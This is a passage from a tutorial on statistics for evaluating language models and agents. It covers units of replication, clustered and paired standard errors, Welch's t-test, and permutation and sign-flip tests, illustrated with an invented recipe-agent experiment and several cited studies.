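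Each calculation can be right, depending on the claim. If the claim is about how this model answers these 1,000 questions, and every answer is a separate random draw, there are 3,000 observations. If the researcher retrained the model before each run, and the claim is about models trained this way, there are three. If the claim is about other questions of the same kind, there are 1,000 observations, each the average of three answers to one question. The standard error is then between 0.9 and 1.5 points. It reaches 1.5 if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, because the repeats then add no information.

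The unit of replication is the thing that is repeated independently to support the conclusion. Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units, which makes results look more precise than they are.

The spread of scores between runs can suggest that answers within a run are not independent. If all the answers were independent, the standard deviation between runs would be at most 1.5 points, and the chance of measuring 3 points or more from three runs would be about 2 percent or less. A spread that large probably means that something moved many answers in a run together. But three scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, so a small spread would not prove that the answers were independent. It is safer to choose the independent unit based on how the experiment was run.

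### What each kind of repetition supports

| Unit | What differs between repetitions | What the conclusion can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Random choice of tokens | This model's answers to these questions |
| Item | The question or patient description | Similar items, for this model |
| Run | Everything that can vary in one execution, including the path an agent takes | Further runs of this agent on this task |
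| Task | The problem the agent has to solve | Similar tasks, for this agent |
| Training seed | Random choices in training | Models trained with this recipe |
| Model | The model itself | Similar models |

The invented recipe-agent experiment runs one agent ten times on one task. Its unit of analysis is the run, so it can show how shuffling the yields affects this agent in this search. A hundred more runs would make that answer more precise but would still provide only one observation about recipe searches in general. In the design with twelve recipe tasks, each run once per condition, the unit is the task, so the conclusion can extend to similar tasks.

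Models are the hardest unit to repeat. Five models from two companies may share training data and methods, so they provide less evidence about language models in general than five unrelated ones would.

### When pooling goes wrong

Researchers can validly pool answers when each answer is sampled independently and the claim covers only the items tested. If a researcher describes one patient to a model in 500 separate conversations, the data contain 500 observations of the model's advice for that description, but only one observation for a claim about patients in general.

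Runs that share a seed may not count as independent. Five runs with the same seed may be nearly identical, and their spread would then mostly reflect noise that the seed does not control. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends seeding every random source, recording the seeds and running the experiment with several different seeds.

An agent's steps within a run are not independent either. If the recipe agent makes 20 attempts in each of five runs, it produces 100 yields, but a lucky early result can influence every later attempt in that run. The same problem arises when a researcher saves a log of ten attempts and has the agent continue from it five times. All five continuations share one history, so they only show what the agent does after that log.

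Each altered run needs its own shuffle. A single shuffle used for all five might put the highest yield beside a recipe that leads to no improvement, and the result would then reflect the effect of that one misleading list. Likewise, 100 runs with a single paraphrase test only that paraphrase. In the invented experiment, every run starts from scratch with its own seed and every altered run has its own shuffle, so there are five independent runs per condition.

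Events outside the experiment can also affect many runs at once. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a study that ran each combination of model and task 100 times through a service that can route requests to different providers. An outage at one provider produced malformed responses that had nothing to do with the agents. The researchers discarded and reissued the affected requests, and assigned each model to a single provider. If all the intact runs happen on Monday and all the altered runs on Tuesday, an outage on Tuesday could look like an effect of the signal, and the repeats in each condition would still give similar results. Alternating between the conditions makes this much less likely.

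### Standard errors for related questions

Much current practice in testing language models follows *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which applied established methods from other sciences to model evaluations. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error then describes how much the score would vary from one sample of questions to another.

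This explains why repeated answers help only up to a point. For n questions with K answers each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

(V + W / K) / n

Here V is the variance in difficulty between questions and W is the average variance between answers to the same question. Repeating each question reduces only W / K. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Going from one answer per question to two reduces the variance by a third, and going from one to four reduces it by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds in total.

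Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this problem. On true-or-false questions, the model then gets each one either always right or always wrong, which removes W but raises V from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as with one sampled answer per question, and repetition can no longer reduce it. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores less noisy.

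#### Clustered questions

Questions often come in groups, or clusters, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. The clustered standard error allows for this:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1 / n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If two questions both score above average, or both below, the product of their differences from the average is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the ordinary standard error is about right. If scores within a cluster are always the same, each cluster counts as one observation.

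Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Ignoring the clusters makes the standard error three times too small on DROP but hardly matters on RACE-H, so the size of the correction can't be predicted from the number of questions per cluster alone. The same formula works for repeated answers, with each question as a cluster. Miller warns against calculating a standard error from all the repeated answers pooled.

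#### Paired comparisons

When two conditions use the same questions or tasks, a researcher can subtract one score from the other on each task and analyse the differences. This removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others, so the same number of runs can detect a smaller effect. With dᵢ as the difference on task i and d̄ as the average difference,

SE(paired) = √( Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n × (n − 1)) )

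Suppose the recipe agent does six tasks, two from each of three types of chemical reaction, with one run per condition:

| Reaction type | Task | Intact | Altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 82 | 74 | 8 |
| 1 | B | 91 | 80 | 11 |
| 2 | C | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| 2 | D | 62 | 55 | 7 |
| 3 | E | 45 | 41 | 4 |
| 3 | F | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| | Mean | 68 | 61 | 7 |

If the researcher ignores the pairing, the standard error of the 7-point difference is 8.9 points, mainly because the tasks differ in difficulty. The paired calculation uses the difference on each task. These differences deviate from their mean of 7 by 1, 4, 2, 0, −3 and −4 points. The squared deviations add up to 46, so the standard error is √(46 / 30) = 1.24 points. With six tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 4 to 10 points.

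But tasks of the same type have similar differences. Miller's formula for paired and clustered data adds up the deviations within each cluster, squares each total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. The totals here are 5, 2 and −7, which gives √(25 + 4 + 49) / 6 = 1.47.

Even that is too low, because the formula assumes many clusters and this example has only three. A simpler approach is to average the differences within each reaction type, which gives 9.5, 8 and 3.5, and treat the three averages as the observations. Their mean has a standard error of 1.80 and a confidence interval from about −1 to 15. The interval includes zero, so although the 7-point effect looked clear, the average effect across other types of reaction could be zero.

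The experiment's design also has to determine which runs are paired. In the original experiment with ten runs, nothing connects the first intact score (66) to the first altered score (59). Pairing the scores in the order listed would give a standard error of 1.9 points for the 7-point gap, compared with 3.2 without pairing. Listing the same scores in other orders would give paired standard errors from 1.0 to 4.4.

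#### Several levels at once

Later experiments have involved several levels of repetition. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, tested programs that design RNA sequences to fold into a target shape. A folding predictor not used in the design process confirmed 29.3 percent of the designs from programs written by language models and 9.5 percent of those from a program written by a human. The comparison used 951 pairs, clustered by target, and the confidence interval for the difference was 10.8 to 29.7 percentage points. Treating the pairs as independent would have given an interval extending less than 4 points either side of the estimate, instead of more than 9.

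Chen and colleagues call an effect established only if its interval excludes zero at the deepest level of resampling in the design. In one comparison, they executed each seed three times, and their main analysis resampled the seeds while keeping each seed's three executions together. They say they chose this method before seeing the result, but acknowledge that they have no timestamped record to prove it. Such a record matters because the choice of resampling unit can determine whether a result is significant.

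### Studies that use more than one unit

In *EURO-5K*, Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues (2026) trained models to find sentences in EU law that require someone to report to an authority. They trained several versions of BERT, a relatively small language model, with five seeds each and compared their F1 scores using Welch's t-test. F1 here combines the share of reporting obligations that the model found with the share of its detections that were correct. A version pretrained on legal text scored 0.883 and the general version scored 0.865, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.31).

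The researchers could train the larger models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, only once. For these they used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of test sentences, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of the recalculated scores shows how much the result depends on which sentences are in the test.

Welch's test on training seeds supports conclusions about new training runs evaluated on the same 788 test sentences, while the bootstrap supports conclusions about how one trained copy of each model would do on new sentences. In the bootstrap comparison, Llama was significantly better than two other large models, Mistral-7B and Saul-7B. That result applies only to those three trained copies, and retraining the models might change their order.

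Koniaris and colleagues argue that the comparison between BERT and the larger models is fair because the bootstrap standard deviations (about 0.02) are similar to those between BERT's training seeds. But the two figures measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the comparison is fair. The standard deviations between seeds also ranged from 0.012 to 0.043 across the four BERT setups, so there is no obvious value to assume for a model trained once. The paper's limitations section acknowledges that the bootstrap leaves out training variance and probably understates the uncertainty. The bootstrap may also understate the uncertainty about new sentences, because the data set comes from only 136 legal acts and sentences from the same act may resemble each other.

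A similar inconsistency appears in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models* (2026). Leckie, Todd and Foster asked five models to name as many animals as possible and studied when the models switched categories, such as from farm animals to sea animals. Each model produced 100 lists with different seeds, and the average list had between 36 and 65 animals, depending on the model. Counting every step from one animal to the next would give thousands of observations per model. Those steps are not independent, because a switch was found to be more likely as the model ran out of strongly activated animals in the current category.

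According to the paper's appendix, every significance test treats each seed as one unit, which avoids this problem, but one test described there does not. To test whether they could control switching, Leckie and colleagues added a chosen pattern to the model's activations and compared the results with those from a random pattern. They pooled the counts of switches across all seeds and used Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions and assumes that every count is independent.

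In Gemma-2-9B, the chosen pattern raised the switch rate from 0.29 to 0.70, and a test with one observation per list would probably still detect such a large effect. The pooled test's p-values may be too small, which matters more for the layers and models where the effect was weak. Because every list came from the same prompt, even 100 independent seeds can't show whether the findings hold for lists of fruit or cities.

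### When runs barely differ

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve models on tasks that require many exact steps, such as reordering a list by swapping neighbouring items. They compared models that wrote out their own reasoning with models that could use an exact solver. Each condition had three runs, labelled with the seeds 42, 2024 and 2025. But the temperature was zero, so the seeds had no effect. The runs differed only because of variation on the servers and in low-level GPU computation.

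On the harder puzzles, GPT-4o scored 28.3 percent without the solver and 89.7 percent with it. The standard deviations between runs were 1.8 and 1.2 points. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, divides the difference between two means by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (89.7 − 28.3) / √((1.8² + 1.2²) / 2) = 61.4 / 1.53 = 40

Researchers often call a Cohen's d of 0.8 large. Guo and colleagues report values above 30 for every model, but warn against reading them as conventional effect sizes because the runs were not independent samples. With individual puzzles as the unit, the standard deviation is about 38 points, and the same difference gives a d of about 1.6.

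The solver clearly helps, whichever unit is used, but this kind of replication can mislead when differences are small. Suppose server noise moves scores by only 0.1 points, and two prompts differ by 0.5 points in three runs each. A t-test on the run scores would give a p-value of about 0.004, even if the difference depended entirely on which puzzles were in the test.

Bootstrapping three runs doesn't solve the problem, because the 95 percent interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. Each resample has a 1 in 27 (3.7 percent) chance of drawing the lowest score all three times, which is more than the 2.5 percent the interval leaves out at each end. The paper therefore reports standard deviations instead.

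Guo and colleagues note that a paired test on the 5,000 individual puzzles would have been stronger and would have needed no more model calls. They couldn't run one because they hadn't linked each puzzle's results across conditions when they saved them. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording the condition, task, item, run and seed for every score, along with the shuffle or paraphrase used.

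## Running Welch's t-test on five runs per condition

Once a researcher knows which runs are independent, a t-test can compare their means. Suppose the recipe agent starts on a new chemical reaction and makes ten more runs, each from scratch with its own seed. Its earlier results are intact in five of the runs and shuffled in the other five. All the calculations from here on use these scores:

| Condition | Scores | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
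|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62, 66, 59, 68, 65 | 64 | 12.5 | 3.54 |
| Altered | 61, 58, 63, 60, 58 | 60 | 4.5 | 2.12 |

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The squared differences from the mean add up to 50 for the intact scores and 18 for the altered ones, and dividing by 4 gives variances of 12.5 and 4.5.

### From ten scores to a p-value

Welch's t-test divides the gap between the two means by the standard error of that gap:

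t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the mean scores in the intact and altered conditions, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. Dividing a variance by the number of runs gives the squared standard error of that condition's mean. When the runs are independent, the two squared standard errors add up:

t = (64 − 60) / √(12.5/5 + 4.5/5) = 4 / √3.4 = 4 / 1.84 = 2.17

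If the researcher knew the true variances, any t above 1.96 would be significant. But the variances are estimates from five runs each, and if they come out too low by chance, t comes out too high. The test allows for this by comparing t with a t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are heavier than those of the normal distribution. How heavy they are depends on the degrees of freedom, ν, which measure how much information the data contain about the spread. Welch's test estimates them with the Welch-Satterthwaite equation:

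ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [ (s₁²/n₁)² / (n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)² / (n₂ − 1) ]

ν = 3.4² / (2.5²/4 + 0.9²/4) = 11.56 / 1.765 = 6.55

With five runs per condition, the degrees of freedom, ν, are 8 when the two sample variances are equal. They fall to 4 when all the variation comes from one condition, because the noise estimate then depends only on that condition's five runs.

In a t-distribution with 6.55 degrees of freedom, the chance of a value beyond 2.17 in either direction is 0.069. The difference is therefore not significant at the 0.05 level. The 95 percent confidence interval uses the same ingredients:

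(x̄₁ − x̄₂) ± t* × SE = 4 ± 2.40 × 1.84, or about −0.4 to 8.4 points

SE is the standard error, 1.84, and t* is the value that leaves 2.5 percent of the distribution in each tail. The interval includes zero, but it also includes a benefit of 8 points, so we can't conclude from a p-value of 0.07 that the agent ignores its earlier results.

The first recipe experiment, which had a 7-point gap, also gives a t of 2.17 and a p-value of about 0.07, because its gap and standard error were both nearly twice as large.

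### Unequal spread and unequal numbers of runs

Student's t-test, the older and better-known version, assumes that both conditions have the same true variance and pools the two samples to estimate it. This is risky when a researcher alters a signal, because the change may also affect the variance. Shuffled yields might increase the spread by sending some runs towards good recipes and others towards bad ones, or reduce it by leading the agent to fall back on the same textbook recipes every time.

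With equal numbers of runs, the choice between Welch's test and Student's makes little difference. Both give the same standard error and t for the ten scores, but Student's always uses 8 degrees of freedom, so its p-value is 0.062 instead of 0.069. Welch's degrees of freedom can't exceed 8 here, so its p-value is never lower than Student's.

The two tests can disagree much more when the numbers of runs differ. Suppose the means and variances stay the same, but one condition has eight runs and the other has four:

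| Runs | Student's p | Welch's p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 intact (variance 12.5), 8 altered (variance 4.5) | 0.032 | 0.10 |
| 8 intact (variance 12.5), 4 altered (variance 4.5) | 0.067 | 0.036 |

Student's pooled variance gives more weight to the condition with more runs. In the first row, that is the less variable condition, so the test underestimates the uncertainty in the mean of the four noisy runs. In the second row, it is the more variable condition, so the test overestimates the uncertainty. Welch's test avoids both errors by dividing each condition's variance by the number of runs in that condition.

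*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) includes an appendix that compares eight runs with four. Jiang trained small versions of Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer architecture, with and without the short convolution, a component that combines each token with the few before it. Jiang changed the model rather than its input, but the statistical problem is the same. On a task that involved tracking how deeply brackets are nested, eight models with the convolution, each trained from a different seed, averaged 51.43 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 2.10 points. Four models without it averaged 4.04 points higher. Jiang used Welch's test because the group sizes were unequal, and reports that the difference was not significant (p > 0.2).

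The four models without the convolution must have had a standard deviation of at least about 4.9 points, more than twice that of the other eight, for a 4-point gap to give such a high p-value in a two-sided test. The smaller group was therefore also more variable, as in the first row of the table. With a standard deviation of 4.9, Student's test would have given a p-value of about 0.07, while Welch's gives 0.2.

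On the bracket task, the 95 percent interval for the effect of removing the convolution must also have been at least as wide as −3.5 to 11.6 points. On Jiang's other two tasks, with four models in each group, removing it lowered accuracy by 6.8 and 12.6 points. Jiang concludes that the convolution's importance depends on the task. The bracket result does look different, but it is too imprecise to show that the convolution has no effect on that task.

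#### Choosing the test in advance

Some researchers first test whether the variances are equal and then choose between Student's and Welch's tests. This works badly with few runs because, as Zimmerman and Zumbo point out, researchers often can't tell from the sample whether the true variances are equal. In the example, the intact variance is 2.8 times the altered one. If the true variances were equal and the scores were normally distributed, the variances of two groups of five would differ by at least that factor about 35 percent of the time. One variance would have to be 9.6 times the other for the difference to be significant.

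Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) recommend using Welch's test by default because they found that it controls false positives better when variances differ and performs almost as well as Student's test when they are equal. In the supplementary data for *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test*, De Winter objects that unequal variances with exactly equal means are often implausible, because something that changes the spread usually changes the mean too. If so, the situation in which Student's test gives too many false positives rarely arises.

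That objection is weaker for altered signals, because shuffled yields could plausibly help some runs by luck and hurt others, leaving the average about the same. Welch's test has little disadvantage when both conditions have five runs, so it is the safer choice. Using the same number of runs in each condition also removes most of the disagreement. The two-sample t-test in SciPy, a Python library, assumes equal variances by default, so researchers have to set `equal_var=False` to run Welch's test.

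### How often the test gives false positives

A test at the 0.05 level should give a false positive 5 percent of the time when there is no effect. Welch's test is an approximation, so researchers have used simulations to check its false positive rate. De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, drew 100,000 pairs of small samples from populations with equal means and counted how often each test found a significant difference.

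| Runs per group | Scores | Student's false positives | Welch's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Normal, equal variances | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 and 3 | Normal, equal variances | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| 5 and 5 | Normal, equal variances | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| 3 and 3 | Normal, one variance 16 times the other | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| 2 and 5 | The same, larger group more variable | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| 5 and 2 | The same, smaller group more variable | 27.1% | 10.4% |
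| 3 and 3 | Both strongly skewed | 3.4% | 2.0% |

With equal variances and equal group sizes, Welch's test is conservative, meaning that it gives fewer false positives than it should. This happens because of how it estimates the degrees of freedom. Derrick, Toher and White (2016) emphasise in *Why Welch's test is Type I error robust* that this estimate is itself random, because it depends on the sample variances. Two small samples almost never have exactly the same variance, even when their populations do, so the estimate is almost always lower than the value Student's test would use.

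Because Welch's test is more conservative than Student's when there are few runs, it is less likely to detect a real effect. In de Winter's simulations with three runs per group and true means two standard deviations apart, Welch's test gave a significant result 37 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for Student's test. With five runs per group, the rates were 77 percent for Welch's test and 79 percent for Student's.

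Welch's test can also give too many false positives, and the worst case in the table is two highly variable runs against five consistent ones. Two runs are too few to estimate a large variance well, and that variance dominates the standard error. A smaller excess of false positives can occur even when the variances are equal. Adusah and Brooks (2011), in *Type I Error Inflation of the Separate-Variances Welch t test*, simulated thousands of combinations of unequal group sizes and found false-positive rates between 4.2 and 7.9 percent. The rate was 4.9 percent for five runs against eight and 6.1 percent for five against 44. A researcher who has many baseline runs and only a few altered ones should expect slightly too many false positives. Using a preliminary test of the variances to choose between the two t-tests did not solve the problem.

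More elaborate ways of calculating the p-value don't necessarily help. *Hypothesis testing for two population means* (2018) compared three versions of Welch's test in twelve scenarios with ten observations per group. The ordinary p-value had an unacceptable error rate in one scenario, a bootstrap version in two, and an "exact" version in six.

Even a test with the right error rate sometimes finds an effect that isn't there. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two groups of five seeds on a simulated running task. Both groups ran the same code for a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, yet their learning curves looked different and Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031.

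Colas and colleagues also describe a way to measure the false-positive rate on real scores instead of simulated ones. A researcher takes many runs of one unchanged condition, repeatedly splits some of them at random into two groups, and counts how often the test finds a difference. With 42 runs of one algorithm and groups of five, Welch's test gave false positives somewhat more than 5 percent of the time. They suspect this happened because the scores formed two clusters. The check needs far more runs than are practical in most agent experiments, but a researcher may already have suitable runs from earlier work with the same agent.

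### Skewed scores and failed runs

Welch's test assumes that the runs are independent and that the scores are roughly normal, or bell-shaped. Five scores are too few to check for normality, so researchers have to rely on what they know about the task. Minitab's *Assistant Two Sample t*, a guide to the company's statistics software, warns that normality may be an issue if either sample has fewer than 15 values.

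In simulations, *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026) found that the t-test kept its false-positive rate near 5 percent when scores could take only certain values or when extreme scores were more common than in a normal distribution. Strong skew, where the extreme scores lie mostly on one side, distorted the rate in small samples.

Skew causes the most trouble when it affects only one condition. If both conditions have the same long tail, its effects partly cancel when the test subtracts one mean from the other. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) reports that Welch's test gave about 10 percent false positives when comparing normal scores with skewed scores that had twice the standard deviation, even in large samples. Scores with a maximum can easily produce this pattern. If the recipe agent usually scores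 between 95 and 100 with intact results, those scores have little room to vary, while its scores with altered results may have a long tail of poor runs.

They recommend using a stricter significance level, such as 0.01, when in doubt. In the ten-run example, a level of 0.01 would raise the smallest significant gap from 4.4 points to 6.6.

#### One bad run

Suppose the last altered run had crashed and scored 0 instead of 58. The researcher could count the 0 or leave the run out:

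| Last altered run | Gap | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 58 | 4.0 | 1.84 | 6.55 | 0.07 | −0.4 to 8.4 |
| Failed, counted as 0 | 15.6 | 12.23 | 4.14 | 0.27 | −17.9 to 49.1 |
| Failed, left out | 3.5 | 1.89 | 6.57 | 0.11 | −1.0 to 8.0 |

Counting the failure nearly quadruples the gap but makes the result less significant, because the standard error grows by a larger factor. In general, with five runs per condition, a single disastrous run can easily hide a significant result but can't produce one. As one of the five scores becomes more extreme, the difference in means and its standard error both approach a fifth of the change in that score. The size of t therefore approaches 1, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.37.

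Jiang tested whether probes could read a running tally from the first layer of GRU and LSTM recurrent networks, with four seeds each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the LSTM seeds averaged 0.10 and hardly varied. Three GRU seeds scored between 0.21 and 0.25, and the fourth scored 1.0. Although every GRU seed scored far above every LSTM seed, Welch's test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.18, because the one perfect score raises the GRU standard deviation to 0.38.

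How to treat a failed run depends on why it failed. If the server went down, the researcher can discard the run and repeat it, as long as the same rule applies in both conditions. If the shuffled yields led the agent to propose impossible recipes until it ran out of attempts, the failure is part of the alteration's effect and should be counted. The researcher should write the rule down before making any runs, because it is hard to choose fairly after seeing which rule gives the lower p-value. When failures are common, comparing failure rates between conditions is more informative than averaging scores with failed runs counted as zeros.

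### Two runs, three runs and runs that never vary

With fewer runs, the standard error grows and the degrees of freedom fall. If the means and variances in the example stayed the same, the results would be:

| Runs per condition | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | t* | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.92 | 1.64 | 5.36 | 0.33 | −11.6 to 19.6 |
| 3 | 2.38 | 3.27 | 3.03 | 0.18 | −3.2 to 11.2 |
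| 5 | 1.84 | 6.55 | 2.40 | 0.07 | −0.4 to 8.4 |

Going from five runs to two makes the standard error only 1.6 times as large but the interval 3.5 times as wide. Most of the widening comes from t*, which grows because two runs provide little information about the spread. De Winter nevertheless concludes that there is no objection in principle to a t-test with two observations per group, if researchers accept that it will detect only enormous effects.

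Sometimes one condition doesn't vary at all. If all five altered runs had scored exactly 60, their variance would be zero and the calculation would become

t = 4 / √(12.5/5 + 0/5) = 4 / 1.58 = 2.53, with ν = 4

The p-value is 0.065, hardly lower than before. Without noise in the altered condition, the standard error is smaller, but only the five intact runs are left to estimate the remaining noise, and these effects nearly cancel. If neither condition varied, the standard error would be zero and t would be undefined. Some software then reports an infinite t and a p-value of zero, but this is not overwhelming evidence.

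A variance of zero needs an explanation before the researcher runs any test. The agent may have reached the maximum score every time, or the scoring may be too coarse to record small differences. The runs may also be identical because they share a seed. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, a blog post about training a small language model, describes a training run repeated with the same seed on a different machine more than a month later. The two models were bit-for-bit identical, with a test loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.691526. Two other seeds gave losses of 3.673453 and 3.653593.

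The post also underestimates the spread across its three runs. It reports a standard deviation of 0.0155, which comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs. Welch's test requires dividing by one less than that number, which gives 0.0190, 22 percent higher.

### One-sided and paired tests

The p-value of 0.069 counts gaps in both directions. A one-sided test counts only gaps in the predicted direction, so it would halve the p-value to 0.035 and make the result significant. A one-sided test is justified if the researcher predicted the direction before seeing any scores and would treat a gap in the opposite direction the same as no gap. A researcher deciding whether to pay for accurate yield measurements might meet both conditions, since they would decline to pay whether the measurements did nothing or did harm.

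Most questions about reliance don't meet the second condition. If the agent did much better with shuffled yields, it would still be using them, and the researcher would want to know why. In Jiang's bracket result, removing a component unexpectedly raised the average accuracy. A one-sided test for a loss of accuracy could not have detected that gain, however large. A researcher who switches to a one-sided test after seeing which mean is higher doubles the false-positive rate to about 10 percent.

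The researcher cannot use a paired test on the ten runs in the example because the design does not match each intact run with an altered one. The researcher could have matched them by giving the agent five different sets of starting ingredients and using each set once per condition.

However, five pairs give only 4 degrees of freedom, which raises t* from 2.40 to 2.78. With the variances in the example, pairing narrows the confidence interval only if the correlation between paired scores is above about 0.3. De Winter found that paired tests work with very few pairs if that correlation is high. Shared starting ingredients could well produce a strong correlation, because some sets would make good recipes easier to find in both conditions. A shared random seed probably would not, since the agent's choices can diverge as soon as it reads different yields.

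## Using permutation tests when runs are few or outputs are text

Welch's test assumes roughly normal scores, which five runs per condition are too few to check. A permutation test avoids that assumption. It compares the observed gap between the conditions with the gap under every possible assignment of the condition labels to the same scores.

### Redividing the ten scores

If altering the signal has no effect, the labels "intact" and "altered" carry no information about the scores. Scores are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability, and every assignment of labels to scores is then equally likely. *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) notes that independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Runs may not be exchangeable if an outside event, such as a server outage, mostly affects one condition.

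The ten scores from the recipe agent add up to 620. The intact scores account for 320 and the altered ones for 300, which gives the 4-point gap. There are 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252 ways to choose which five scores to label "intact". The gap is at least 4 points in the observed direction whenever those five add up to 320 or more:

| Sum of the five scores labelled "intact" | Gap | Number of ways |
|---|---|---|
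| 324 | 5.6 | 1 |
| 323 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 322 | 4.8 | 2 |
| 321 | 4.4 | 2 |
| 320 | 4.0 | 5 |

Eleven divisions reach that gap. Swapping the labels in each gives eleven more with the same gap in the opposite direction, so

p = 22 / 252 = 0.087

Welch's test gave 0.069. Most of the difference between the two tests' p-values comes from ties, because ten of the 22 divisions have a gap of exactly 4 points. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) explains that a permutation test counts ties as equally extreme, which can raise the p-value and makes the test conservative. Welch's test uses a smooth curve, on which exact ties have no weight. Counting each tie as half would give 17 / 252 = 0.067, close to Welch's result. Leaving ties out would give 12 / 252 = 0.048 and a false claim of significance. Rounding errors in computed means can hide ties, so comparing sums is safer when the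 scores are whole numbers.

The null hypothesis of Welch's test is that the two conditions have equal mean scores, while the permutation test is exact only for the hypothesis that they have the same distribution of scores. The permutation test is therefore suitable for testing whether the agent relies on its yields at all, but it can mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the yields raise the average score, because shuffling them might change only the spread. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) states that a permutation test for equal distributions is not generally valid as a test of equal means, even in large samples.

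This matters most when the numbers of runs differ, because the permutation test then has the same weakness as Student's t-test. Mixing the scores gives a squared standard error of roughly s₁²/n₂ + s₂²/n₁, which divides each group's variance by the other group's number of runs. In the earlier example with four intact runs and eight altered ones, this is about 2.7 instead of 3.7, so the test reports an effect too often when there is none. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) recommends permuting a studentized statistic (one divided by its standard error), such as Welch's t. The test is then exact when the distributions are identical, and approximately right in large samples when only the means are equal.

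With five runs per condition, a permutation test gives the same p-value whether it uses Welch's t or the gap. The total spread of the ten scores is fixed, so splitting them into two groups with a larger gap leaves less spread within the groups and always gives a larger t.

### The smallest p-value a design can give

The most extreme result possible is that every score in one condition beats every score in the other. Even then, the observed division and its mirror image both count. With n runs per condition, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n runs from 2n:

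| Runs per condition | Ways to divide the runs | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

A two-sided permutation test comparing three runs with three others can't reach p = 0.05, whatever the data. In the study by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o's three runs with an exact solver beat its three runs without one by 61 points. The test would give p = 0.10 for those six scores, and it would give the same value if the gap were half a point and the scores still didn't overlap.

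Welch's test can give a far smaller p-value for those runs because it assumes normality. If scores within a condition are normally distributed and vary by only a point or two, a 61-point gap is almost impossible by chance. The permutation test doesn't assume normality. A researcher with three runs per condition has to assume a distribution for the scores, do more runs, or use a smaller unit, such as the individual puzzle, if that suits the claim being tested.

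Four runs per condition can reach significance only if the two conditions' scores don't overlap, because the second-smallest possible p-value is 4 / 70 = 0.057. Adding runs to only one condition also helps. Three intact runs and five altered ones can be divided in 56 ways, so the smallest p-value is at most 2 / 56 = 0.036, although the unequal numbers make the test sensitive to unequal variances again.

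The permutation test can be less cautious than Welch's test. In Jiang's comparison of GRU and LSTM networks, Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.18 because of one perfect score. The permutation test gives 2 / 70 = 0.029 because the two sets of scores don't overlap.

### Flipping signs in paired designs

When each intact run has a matching altered run, the sign-flip test swaps labels only within pairs. Each swap reverses the sign of that pair's difference, so n pairs have 2ⁿ possible sign patterns. The test counts the patterns whose mean difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models that edit program code, states the test's assumption that each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative if there is no effect.

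In the earlier example with six recipe tasks, the differences were 8, 11, 9, 7, 4 and 3 points, all in favour of intact yields. Of the 64 possible sign patterns, only the observed one and its complete reversal give a mean difference of at least 7 points in either direction, so p = 2/64 = 0.031. If task F had instead favoured the altered yields by 3 points, four patterns would count and p would be 0.0625. With six pairs, the result can be significant at the 0.05 level only if every difference has the same sign.

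The smallest two-sided p-value is 2 / 2ⁿ:

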